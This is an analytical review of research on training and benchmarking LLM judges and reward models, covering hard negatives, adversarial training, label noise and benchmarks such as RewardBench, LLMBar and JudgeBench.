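All six scores rose, though the gain on harmful content was about the size of the variation between runs. The trained judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which averaged 78.6 without training on these criteria. But the judge trained on single answers also beat Gemini, by nine points.

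The paper gives two conditions under which pairs help such a judge. Let θ* be the parameters that work best on single answers and L the loss on the pairs.

- ∇L(θ*) ≈ 0. A judge that handles single answers well should already get the pairs right, so that training on them doesn't pull it away from its actual job.
- uᵀHu ≫ 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L and u is any change to the parameters that affects how the judge applies the criterion. The loss should rise steeply when the judge starts to apply the criterion wrongly.

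Unrelated answers meet the gradient condition but not the curvature condition. For example, the temperature checker described earlier scores an answer as aT + bK, where a is 6 and b, the weight on correctness, is 0. The second derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to b is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the score gap. When the wrong answer is about France, Δ is 6 and the second derivative is 0.0025. When the wrong answer is "90 °C", Δ is 0 and the second derivative is 0.25, a hundred times as large.

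The paper argues that CPA's pairs should meet both conditions, but doesn't measure either one. Instead it tests a prediction. Developers often train one judge on single answers and another on pairs, then average their parameters. Averaging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way towards the pair-trained judge. For a single parameter, training on everything together gives approximately

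θ_joint = (w h₁ θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂ θ₂) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂),

where w is the share of single answers in the data, θ₁ and θ₂ are the best values for single answers and for pairs, and h₁ and h₂ are the second derivatives of the two losses. If a parameter hardly affects the loss on pairs, h₂ is near zero and the parameter stays at θ₁. The paper therefore predicts that joint training will beat averaging, and it did. The averaged judges scored 86.6, which is worse than training on single answers alone. A judge trained only on the pairs scored 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. These contrasts were useful only as a supplement to ordinary labelled answers.

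None of these comparisons isolates the effect of harder negatives, because adding the pairs also nearly doubled the training examples, from 6,872 to 13,156 across the six criteria. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which would be to add the same number of pairs with an answer borrowed from another question. Each judge was also trained only once, so the differences between runs reflect repeated testing, not repeated training.

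It is also unclear how hard the pairs are. The paper describes the two answers in a pair as differing only in whether they meet the criterion, but the answers in its printed example differ in almost every way. Someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger, and the original answer gives odd tips about standing within ten feet. The rewritten answer is a refusal followed by advice on personal safety. A judge could tell them apart by looking for "I cannot".

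For the correctness criterion, the same question can also appear in both training and testing, with a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. A rewritten training answer could therefore closely resemble a test answer, which may explain some of the gain.

### Steps taken from later in the solution

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, uses later steps of the same solution as negatives, such as the roots of a quadratic equation given before the simplification that leads to them. They evaluated several versions of the training with PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judging.

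| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (existing judge) | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 pairs from human labels | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| The same pairs, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs including later steps, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs including later steps, compared in pairs, from easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

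With the new negatives, the judge accepted far fewer wrong steps but rejected more correct ones, and its overall score rose by 0.7 (third and last rows). But it also trained on eleven times as many pairs. The fourth row shows that the extra data did little when the judge learned from each step separately, so the training method matters too. Agrawal and colleagues did not train a judge on random negatives. They dismiss steps from other problems as often too easy, which is plausible, but we don't know how much of the improvement 120,000 random steps would have produced.

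Some of the new negatives are arguably mislabelled. A good mathematician may skip a routine simplification and write the roots directly, but that step would be a negative in the training data. This could be one reason the judge became more likely to reject correct steps.

The "hard" training pairs were also easier than their description suggests. Agrawal and colleagues started with about 220,000 pairs, discarded those the judge ranked wrongly, and trained on 132,000. In more than half of these (75,000), the judge already scored the correct step at least half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A later step may look tricky to a person but still be easy for this judge.

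The gains varied by type of error. On circular reasoning, which resembles stating a result too early, the score rose from 55.0 to 66.0, but the judge trained on human labels alone had already reached 63.2, so most of this gain can't be credited to the new negatives. On ProcessBench, where the judge has to find the first mistake in a solution, the F1 score rose slightly on grade-school problems, from 81.8 to 82.4, and fell on olympiad problems, from 66.7 to 64.8.

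The judge was nevertheless more useful than the original for training another model. A small model trained with PRISM's scores as its reward solved 42.5% of grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% when the original judge supplied the reward. On all but one set of competition problems, the differences were small and neither reward was consistently better. On the remaining set, the model trained with PRISM's scores solved 9.6%, compared with 3.6% with the original judge.

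### A model that learns to write convincing errors

A fixed set of negatives gets easier as the judge improves. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, tried to prevent this by training a generator and a judge against each other. The generator changes a correct step and receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the judge catches it, and −1 if it is still correct. The judge receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

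One of their examples shows the errors becoming subtler. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem is to find the probability of then rolling a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly worked out a probability of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the unweighted average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

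Half of the judge's training steps were correct. The other half were incorrect steps from the current generator and earlier versions. The earlier versions were included so that the judge would still catch the older, easier errors.

Juneja and colleagues then used the judge to guide four models on problems from five tests. They compared it with ReST-MCTS, which trains a judge on steps found by searching through partial solutions. They report an average gain of 3.4 points, but averaging the 20 results they print gives 2.3. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at 5.2 points. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the new judge did almost a point worse. This fits the idea that harder negatives help with unfamiliar errors.

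It doesn't establish that idea, because the two judges also differ in where their steps and labels came from. The results for two of the four models include a baseline called "Hard Neg.", which scored 3.3 and 5.6 points lower than the adversarially trained judge. If that baseline learned from a fixed set of hard negatives, it would be the most relevant comparison in the paper, but the paper never describes it.

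Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee good results. Juneja and colleagues adapted an earlier method, in which a generator looks for outputs that two reward models disagree about. With GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four models, a judge trained this way averaged 76.1, compared with 83.3 for Juneja and colleagues' own judge. Taking the most common answer from several sampled solutions, without any trained judge, scored 75.3. Agrawal and colleagues point out a weakness of the earlier method, which assumes that outputs unlike the training data are wrong.

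A judge trained this way can also miss errors that the generator never learned to make. Juneja and colleagues' judge accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate one by one, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. They suspect that their generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, could not produce errors about the conditions of theorems. In a separate experiment, using a larger model as the generator helped more than using one as the judge, though the larger model was also from an older generation.

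### When easier pairs worked as well or better

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, found that easier pairs gave better results, but they were training a chatbot and not a judge. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score of an answer y to a prompt x replaced by

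β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the gap, the better the chatbot did on AlpacaEval 2.

Their explanation is that DPO can make a good answer less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the chosen answer's score falls from 0 to −2 and the rejected answer's score falls from 0 to −5, the loss improves, although the chatbot is now less likely to write either one. This happens more readily when the answers are similar, since lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. A fall in both scores is a problem for a chatbot, which has to write the good answer, but does no harm in a reward model, which only has to rank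 that answer higher.

As a remedy, Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which applies DPO only to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5. In a second stage, it trains the chatbot to write the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs. MixDPO did better than plain DPO on three tests. But the second stage never uses the rejected answers, so the improvement shows that these pairs contain good answers to imitate, not that their negatives are useful.

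The rating gap is also an unreliable measure of how hard a negative is to reject. As the boiling point of water, "90 °C" deserves a far lower rating than "100 °C", so the large gap would make the pair count as easy, even though a judge has to know some physics to reject the wrong answer. Two good essays might differ by 0.5 only because the model that rated them was inconsistent, so pairs with small gaps probably have more wrong labels. In pairs with large gaps, the chosen answer may also be better, since a large gap requires one high rating, and training on better answers could by itself help a chatbot.

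These findings provide little evidence about judges, but they have influenced how people train judges. Agrawal and colleagues discarded the pairs that their judge ranked wrongly, and they cite research of this kind as their reason.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence about scorers. They trained theirs to prefer a real image caption to an altered copy, using three sets of negatives made from the same 21,521 captions. In the first set they changed one detail per caption, in the second three, and in the third every colour, number, size and spatial word they could, an average of 13.6 changes per caption. Negatives with only one wrong detail are much harder to spot.

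| Details changed | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| 13.6 on average | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Although the training task went from fairly hard to almost trivial, neither benchmark score changed by more than a point. In other runs, ordering the negatives from easy to hard or from hard to easy moved the score by at most 1.4 points.

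However, all three kinds of negative were on topic. The same researchers had found that using only captions of other images as negatives produced a poor scorer. Together, these results suggest that replacing off-topic negatives with on-topic ones that contain a real error matters most, and that making the error subtler adds little, much as in the earlier study of code completion. But a judge trained by adjusting all its parameters might gain more from subtle errors than this single-layer scorer did.

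On the general-preferences subset of VL-RewardBench, the scorer trained on single changes got 63.0% right, compared with 54.7% for the one trained on many changes. This is weak evidence that harder negatives train better judges, because the subset has only 181 pairs and the difference could be chance.

### Mislabelled negatives

Hard negatives are more likely to have the wrong label, and a wrong label has a large effect once a judge is mostly right. If the judge scores the better item in a pair 2 points higher, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.12 when the label is correct and 0.88 when it is reversed, so one reversed label cancels about seven correct ones.

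We can work out where this leads. Suppose a fraction η of the labels on a group of similar pairs are correct. The average loss is

−η log σ(Δ) − (1 − η) log σ(−Δ),

and it is lowest at Δ = log(η / (1 − η)), as Li and colleagues show. With 95% of labels correct, the best gap is 2.9. With 70% correct it is 0.85, and with half correct it is zero. Random mistakes thus weaken a judge's preferences, but they reverse a preference only if most of the labels are wrong. That can happen with negatives selected for difficulty, as it did in Qu and colleagues' search data.

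Labelling mistakes often aren't random, and adversarial training can exploit them. Juneja and colleagues use a program to label each of the generator's steps by comparing it with a reference step. The program checks that the two are similar in length and wording, then compares their formulas and numbers. A valid step that takes a different route might fail these checks. If the program marks such a step as wrong and the judge rightly accepts it, the generator gets the full reward and the judge gets a penalty. The generator can therefore earn rewards from the program's errors as well as the judge's. The paper doesn't report how often the program is wrong.

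CPA relies on a second model to catch mislabelled answers. This check is necessary because DeepSeek-V3.2, which writes the answers, averaged only 71.8 when it judged the six criteria itself. Hard negatives were also more difficult to make for some criteria than for others. CPA obtained an accepted pair for 99% of the answers about whether a text reads as human-written, but for only 85% of those about correctness. Some of the missing pairs were presumably bad rewrites, and others may have been good ones that the checking model wrongly rejected.

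### Negatives that reveal who wrote them

Even correctly labelled negatives can teach a model the wrong lesson if they come from a different author than the positives. Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The model's captions look like ideal hard negatives because they were fluent, on topic and contained the model's natural mistakes.

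The scorer got 36% of pairs right on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would get 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that the scorer had learned to recognize human writing. Models wrote both answers in each of the benchmark's pairs, and the more human-looking answer tended to be worse.

The scorer also did harm when used to choose the best of 16 captions. It did worse than random choice in all four settings. In one, 42.2% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37.0% of captions chosen at random.

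They then trained a scorer on the model's own captions paired with altered copies, so that both captions in each pair had the same author. It got 68.9% right on the same benchmark, about as well as a scorer trained on altered human captions. So model-written text caused no problem as long as it appeared on both sides of the pair.

Using different authors can also be safe if each writes the better answer equally often. In CPA, the original and rewritten answers come from different sources, but half of the original answers meet the criterion. The rewritten answer is therefore better in about half of the pairs, so a judge gains almost nothing by recognizing DeepSeek's style. But in some of Park and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4 wrote only the worse answers, which could teach a judge to distrust GPT-4's style.

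### Judges trained on yesterday's mistakes

A negative is useful only if it resembles the mistakes the judge will have to catch. Li and colleagues found that scorers trained on altered captions could pick the original over a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But this skill did not carry over to a captioning model's own mistakes. When the scorers chose among 16 captions that the model had written normally, their choices were no more accurate than its default caption.

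They then trained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong outputs from the models it would judge, using automatic checks to label them. The captions it chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the default captions did. On a second set of captioning prompts, a version trained without any of those prompts still reduced such mentions by 4.1 points. The same check labeled the training captions and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

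This scorer got 61.5% on the standard test, VL-RewardBench, while the one it replaced got 67.9%. A developer choosing between them by benchmark score would have picked the one that was worse at choosing captions.

A trained judge can become outdated, because negatives taken from an older model may not cover a new model's mistakes, however hard those negatives once were. Juneja and colleagues argue that judges trained on fixed data become less useful as the models they guide get stronger. As evidence, they report that the ReST-MCTS judge was 1.6 points better than the best prompting method with a 12-billion-parameter model, but 7.6 points worse with a 27-billion-parameter one. The second figure seems to come from a misprint. It uses an average of 72.6 for the judge, but the five test results in the same row average 79.9, which puts the judge less than a point behind. The argument is still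 reasonable, but these numbers give it little support.

Generating new negatives from each new model would keep the training data current, at least for tasks where a program can check the answers.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of difficulty, a developer would train the same judge twice on the same questions and chosen answers, changing only the negatives. No existing study fully does this.

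| Comparison | Same number of pairs? | Equally reliable labels? | Same length, style and author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*: with and without pairs | No, one judge had none | Not measured | No, but each author is right about equally often |
| Agrawal and colleagues: with and without later steps | No, 132,000 and 12,000 | Probably not, as a later step can be valid | Same author within a solution, length not controlled |
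| Juneja and colleagues: adversarial training and ReST-MCTS | Not reported | No, the labels come from different methods | No |
| Pang and colleagues: large and small rating gaps | Yes, 5,000 each | Probably not, as small gaps are less reliable | Not controlled |
| Li and colleagues: one change and many | Yes, 21,521 each | Nearly, though one change is more likely to leave a caption true | Yes |

Wang and colleagues compared negatives made by modifying the instruction with negatives made by requesting a bad answer. They used the same set of instructions for both, but did not match the negatives for length or label accuracy. Li and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled, but it has no off-topic negatives and trains only a small scorer.

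A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. One model could write a correct answer and a near miss for every question. The easy negative would be the model's correct answer to a different question of the same kind, with a similar length. If the question asked for the boiling point of water, the near miss might give the freezing point of mercury, and the easy negative might give the height of a mountain. The same model would then have written every answer, and length would not reveal the label.

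People or a program would have to check the near misses, since more of them than of the easy negatives will be acceptable answers. The developer could remove the mislabelled ones and the matching easy pairs, so both training sets stay the same size. A second version of the experiment could leave the mistakes in and reverse the same share of labels in the easy set, which would show how much of any difference comes from bad labels.

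Both judges should train for the same number of steps. A third judge, trained on half of each set, would be worth adding, because the dialogue scorers trained on only one kind of negative often did badly on the other. The test should use natural errors from models that wrote none of the training answers. If the same procedure produced both the test negatives and the near misses, the judge trained on near misses would have an advantage unrelated to their difficulty.

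## Do judges that pass easy comparisons pass hard ones?

Judges that pass easy comparisons often fail hard ones. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 80 reward models on pairs of ordinary chat answers and on a harder set of chat pairs. ArmoRM, Starling-RM-34B and RM-Mistral-7B each ranked 96.9% of the ordinary pairs correctly, but scored 76.8%, 57.2% and 58.1% respectively on the hard ones. Among the 20 open models with the best overall scores, SOLAR had the lowest score on the ordinary pairs (81.6%) but the second highest on the hard ones (68.6%).

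### What an average hides

Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test are easy, and a judge gets all of those right but guesses on the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. In general, if a share e of the pairs is easy, the score is

A = e · a_easy + (1 − e) · a_hard,

where a_easy and a_hard are the judge's accuracies on the two kinds of pair. A judge that is right on 90% of both kinds also scores 90%, so the total can't tell it apart from the guesser.

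The total score can even rank judges in the wrong order. A judge that gets 90% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard pairs right scores 88%, two points below the guesser, though it is far better on the pairs that require judgment. A judge that gets every easy pair right but only 20% of the hard ones still scores 84%.

Progress on hard pairs is also difficult to see in such a test. An increase in accuracy from 50% to 60% on those pairs raises the total by two points, which a reader could easily attribute to chance.

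### When the worse answer looks better

LLMBar, the test by Zeng and colleagues, has 100 "Natural" pairs and 319 adversarial ones. The table shows how they made the worse answers, GPT-4's accuracy in 2023, and Starling-RM-34B's accuracy, which Lambert and colleagues measured later.

| Subset | Pairs | Worse answer | GPT-4, plain prompt | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | From existing preference data, checked by hand | 93.5 | 91.0 |
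| Neighbor | 134 | Answers a similar instruction from the same data set | 64.2 | 31.3 |
| GPTInst | 92 | Answers an instruction that GPT-4 altered | 76.6 | 39.1 |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an unhelpful answer that looks good | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 46 | Devised by hand | 75.0 | 47.8 |

In the Neighbor pairs, a weak model usually wrote the right answer and a stronger model or a person wrote the wrong one, so the more polished answer tends to be wrong. In RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the more polished answer tends to be right, because many of those pairs compare a strong model such as GPT-4 Turbo with a much weaker one. A scorer that rewards polish would do very well on the ordinary pairs and worse than chance on Neighbor, and Starling's scores fit this pattern.

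The GPTOut pairs were hard to produce. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a bad answer that looked good, it mostly wrote answers that were either correct or obviously wrong. Developers have the same trouble when they request bad answers for training.

Subjective labels don't explain why judges fail these pairs, since two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80, compared with 66% agreement in AlpacaFarm, an earlier preference collection. Telling GPT-4 to put honest execution of the instruction first raised its average over the adversarial subsets from 73.1% to 80.8%. Also asking it to reason before its verdict lowered the average to 76.6%, because the reasoning often focused on the surface qualities of the more attractive answer. The best prompt, which had GPT-4 write its own criteria and reference answer, raised the average to 82.8%.

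Some models show the opposite pattern. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 83.6% of the Neighbor pairs right but only 71.0% of the Natural pairs and 57.3% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. A developer who screened judges on ordinary pairs first would have rejected it before finding out that it did well on Neighbor pairs.

### The same answer in three styles

*RM-Bench* (2024) directly measures how much style influences judges. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts has three right answers and three wrong ones, with one of each in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed formatted style. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that a comparison is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

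A scorer that judged only by style and preferred the more elaborate answer would get 100% of the easy comparisons right, 50% of the normal ones and none of the hard ones. Each group has three comparisons, so the scorer's overall average would be 50%. Balancing the styles keeps a shortcut from raising the average, and the three group scores show which shortcut a model is using. Of the nearly 40 reward models in the original paper, even the best struggled to beat chance when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

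"Easy" here assumes a judge that likes elaborate answers. A judge that had learned to distrust formatting would find the hard comparisons easy.

### Right and wrong answers from one model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, removed most differences in style by taking both answers from the same model. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some tries and wrong on others. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The 350 pairs cover university exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming, all with answers that a program can check. A second check removed answers that the program had rejected only for their format, since a judge could have spotted those without understanding the question.

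GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge of these pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest, the best score in the paper.

Tan and colleagues understate GPT-4o's performance when they describe it as barely better than guessing. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge didn't contradict itself. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25% under this rule, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. The very low scores of some older trained judges, such as 13.1% for PandaLM, may therefore reflect inconsistency more than a preference for wrong answers.

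Reward models show a clearer gap between easy and hard tests. The strongest scored 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, but none of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored above 64.3% on JudgeBench, and four of them scored exactly 50.0% on its programming pairs. Tan and colleagues suspect that reward models had trained on data from the same source as the RewardBench pairs. Some of RewardBench's labels can also be guessed from response length.

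Judging these pairs depends in large part on knowing the answer. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions itself, close to its 56.6% accuracy as a judge. The two scores differed more within some subjects. In mathematics, it was more accurate as a judge (75.0%) than as a solver (58.9%). In programming, it solved 73.8% of the questions but was only 59.5% accurate as a judge, apparently because a bug is easier to avoid than to find in someone else's program.

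Models also do worse on JudgeBench when they judge their own answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. This matters to anyone who trains a model with itself as the judge, because the model will be comparing its own answers.

### Three wrong answers instead of one

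*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced pairs of answers with groups of four. In most of the test, only one of the four is right. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

Part of that drop comes from using three wrong answers instead of one. If a reward model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three about 0.9³ = 73% of the time, a drop of 17 points even though the negatives are no harder. The mistakes are not actually independent, since a right answer with a low score tends to score below all three wrong answers, so the format probably accounts for less than 17 points.

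The differences between subjects are more informative. The Focus section follows LLMBar, in which a model slightly rewrites a user's prompt and the answers to the rewritten prompt become the negatives. The Precise Instruction Following section adds a condition, such as avoiding the letter "u", and uses a program to check which answers meet it.

| Model | Focus | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
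|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

The first two columns both test instruction following. QRM, a reward model, almost always detected an answer to a different prompt but was only 12 points above chance at detecting a broken condition. So the kind of near miss that made LLMBar hard in 2023 had become easy for specialised reward models by 2025, but those models had not become good at checking answers against instructions in general. Gemini, which had no such specialised training, had scores that varied much less across the columns.

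Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for published reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They take this as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

Reward models that score better on the harder test also tend to be better at choosing among answers. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with how good the answers were when the reward model picked the best of 16. The test's Focus section was among those with the weakest relation to this. When reward models were used to train another model by reinforcement learning, the benefit of a higher score levelled off early, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. It mattered more whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same family of models.

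### Scores in 2026

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested newer judges on LLMBar and on PandaLM's test set, a broad collection of answer pairs with human preferences. Increasing the size of the Qwen3 judges from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters barely changed their accuracy on PandaLM, from 77.9% to 76.9%, but raised it on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%. A developer with only the PandaLM results would have chosen the small judge, which costs less to run but scores below chance on LLMBar.

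The best judge Yang and colleagues tried on LLMBar, GLM-5.1, scored 90.0%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the plain prompt and 87.2% with the best one, weighting its results by the size of each subset. The second figure is within the margin of error of GLM-5.1's score, so GLM-5.1 isn't clearly better than GPT-4 was with its best prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better, but experts agree on only about 94% of the pairs, so there is little room left to measure improvement on LLMBar.

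More accurate judges were also more consistent. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict on 32.0% of the LLMBar pairs when the answers swapped places, while MiniMax's judges did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. Asking the same judge several times hardly helped, because it repeated its mistakes. Taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Combining different judges doesn't solve the problem either. Judges that share a weakness for polished answers will agree with each other when polish misleads them. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took majority votes from panels of judges on five benchmarks. The panels' error rate was highest on LLMBar, at 37.1%, compared with 19.4% on a test of spotting invented facts. They then used signs such as disagreement and sensitivity to the order of the answers to rank the verdicts by how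 likely they were to be right. Even in the top half of the LLMBar verdicts, 23.8% were wrong.

### What did the Self-Taught Evaluator learn?

The Self-Taught Evaluator gained most on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, some of which have negatives built much like its own training negatives. The scores that Wang and colleagues report for each test give an idea of how much of the gain this resemblance could explain:

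| Test | Before training | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| HelpSteer2, held-out pairs | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

(The overall gain on RewardBench is slightly smaller than the published 75.4 to 88.3. The first figure evidently includes a fifth section of older preference data, and the second doesn't. On the four sections above, the starting model averages 76.1.)

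The hard chat section has 456 pairs, made up of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 from MT-Bench. In 226 of them, the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, the worse answer responds to a different instruction. The GPTInst pairs were made in nearly the same way as the judge's training data.

A rise of 25.3 points means about 115 more correct pairs. If the starting model already got nine in ten of the Natural and MT-Bench pairs right, as good judges usually do, at most 14 of the 115 could come from those pairs. The other hundred or so would have to come from the 319 adversarial pairs, most of which include an answer to a different instruction.

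The gains after the first round look especially narrow. The judge gained another 15.2 points on hard chat and 5.8 on safety, but only 2.6 on HelpSteer2 and nothing on MT-Bench, and it lost a little on ordinary chat and on reasoning. We would expect this if it was getting better at noticing one kind of mistake.

Other results suggest that the matching construction doesn't explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on HelpSteer2's human-labelled pairs, which have no modified instructions, and its hard chat score rose to 70.0, so ordinary preference data can produce 11 of the 25 points. When they used coding instructions, apparently with the same recipe for the negatives, the starting model's score fell to 55.9, so the kind of instruction matters as well as the recipe. LLMBar's instructions are mostly general requests, which are probably more like the reasoning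 instructions than the coding ones.

The safety gain needs a different explanation, since those pairs mostly consist of a refusal and an answer that complies. Training on coding instructions raised the safety score to 85.3, almost as much as one round of training on reasoning instructions did. The coding data should not teach a judge when to refuse. Perhaps the starting model had a bias, such as favouring the more forthcoming answer, that almost any training in judging corrects.

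Disagreement between human raters could also explain the small gain on MT-Bench. They agree with each other only about 80% of the time, so a judge that starts at 77.8% has almost no room to improve. HelpSteer2's labels are noisy too, so a judge could become much better at finding real errors without gaining much on either test.

The published numbers allow only a rough inference, but I think the gain has two sources. General training could account for roughly 11 points, and up to 14 may depend on training negatives that resemble the test's. Even those 14 points could reflect a real skill, checking whether an answer fits the request, though it is narrower than the score suggests. Scores for each LLMBar subset would settle much of this. A gain confined to Neighbor and GPTInst would suggest that the similar negatives were responsible, while a similar gain on GPTOut and Manual would suggest a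 broader improvement.

### Ranking systems of similar ability

Developers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks whole systems in the same order as people. This check can hide failures on individual answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of chatbots in which automatic measures ranked the systems perfectly, although their agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

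The range of systems in the comparison matters a great deal. Suppose the judge's average score for a system is the system's true quality plus an independent error. If quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of s, and the error has a standard deviation of t, the correlation between score and quality is

s / √(s² + t²).

With s = 3 and t = 1, the correlation is 0.95. If the systems are close in quality, so that s = 0.5, the correlation is 0.45 even though the judge's errors are the same.

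*The Progress Illusion* (2025) found that, in practice, judges' correlation with human judgments does fall when the systems are close in ability. By the formula above, this can happen even if the judge's errors are no larger on close systems. But it still means that a high correlation over a wide range of systems is weak evidence that a judge can compare a new version of a model with the previous one, which is the comparison developers usually care about.

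Judges may also become less reliable as the answers they judge improve. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT agreed less with people about the consistency and fluency of summaries when the system that wrote them was better. ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words, showed no significant drop in agreement. This suggests that ChatGPT's drop wasn't only due to a narrower range of quality among the better systems' summaries, although ROUGE may have agreed less with people to begin with, leaving less room for a drop.

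### Agents and research proposals

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Judges compare two complete records of an agent's work, including its messages, its calls to other software and the results. The 1,171 pairs contain both natural and planted mistakes. Models scored each record from 1 to 5, and the pairs include near misses, whose scores differ by one point, and easier pairs, whose scores differ by two or more.

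The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, and no judge did well on everything. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the pairs about refusing unsafe requests, but on only 45.8% of the pairs from the hardest planning tasks with several user turns. With only 73 such pairs, the second score can't be distinguished from guessing. Judges rewarded agents for making unnecessary calls and for retrying a failed call without changing anything, so some of their mistakes were new forms of those known from chat judges.

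In the main results, "easy" and "hard" describe the task's complexity, not the gap between the two records. GPT-5's score fell from 64.0% on the easier planning tasks to 45.8% on the harder ones, which shows that complicated tasks are difficult to judge, but not how much more difficult near misses are. Length is part of the problem, since several judges fell below chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens.

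The labels also limit how hard the test can be. They come from other models, and Wang, Hu and colleagues discarded any pair on which a final model comparison contradicted the scores. This makes the labels more reliable but removes pairs that are too close for the labelling models to rank consistently. Two people who checked a sample agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the kind of task).

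A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. When Qwen-Plus chose among four attempts by an agent on a separate test of tool use, the agent scored 55.1, compared with 49.3 for a random choice and 61.5 for a perfect one. Qwen-Plus thus achieved almost half of the possible gain over random choice, while a judge that scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench achieved almost none.

Research proposals are even harder to judge, because no program can check which of two is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the model may be no better than guessing, but its gap from the human estimate is unlikely to be due to chance.

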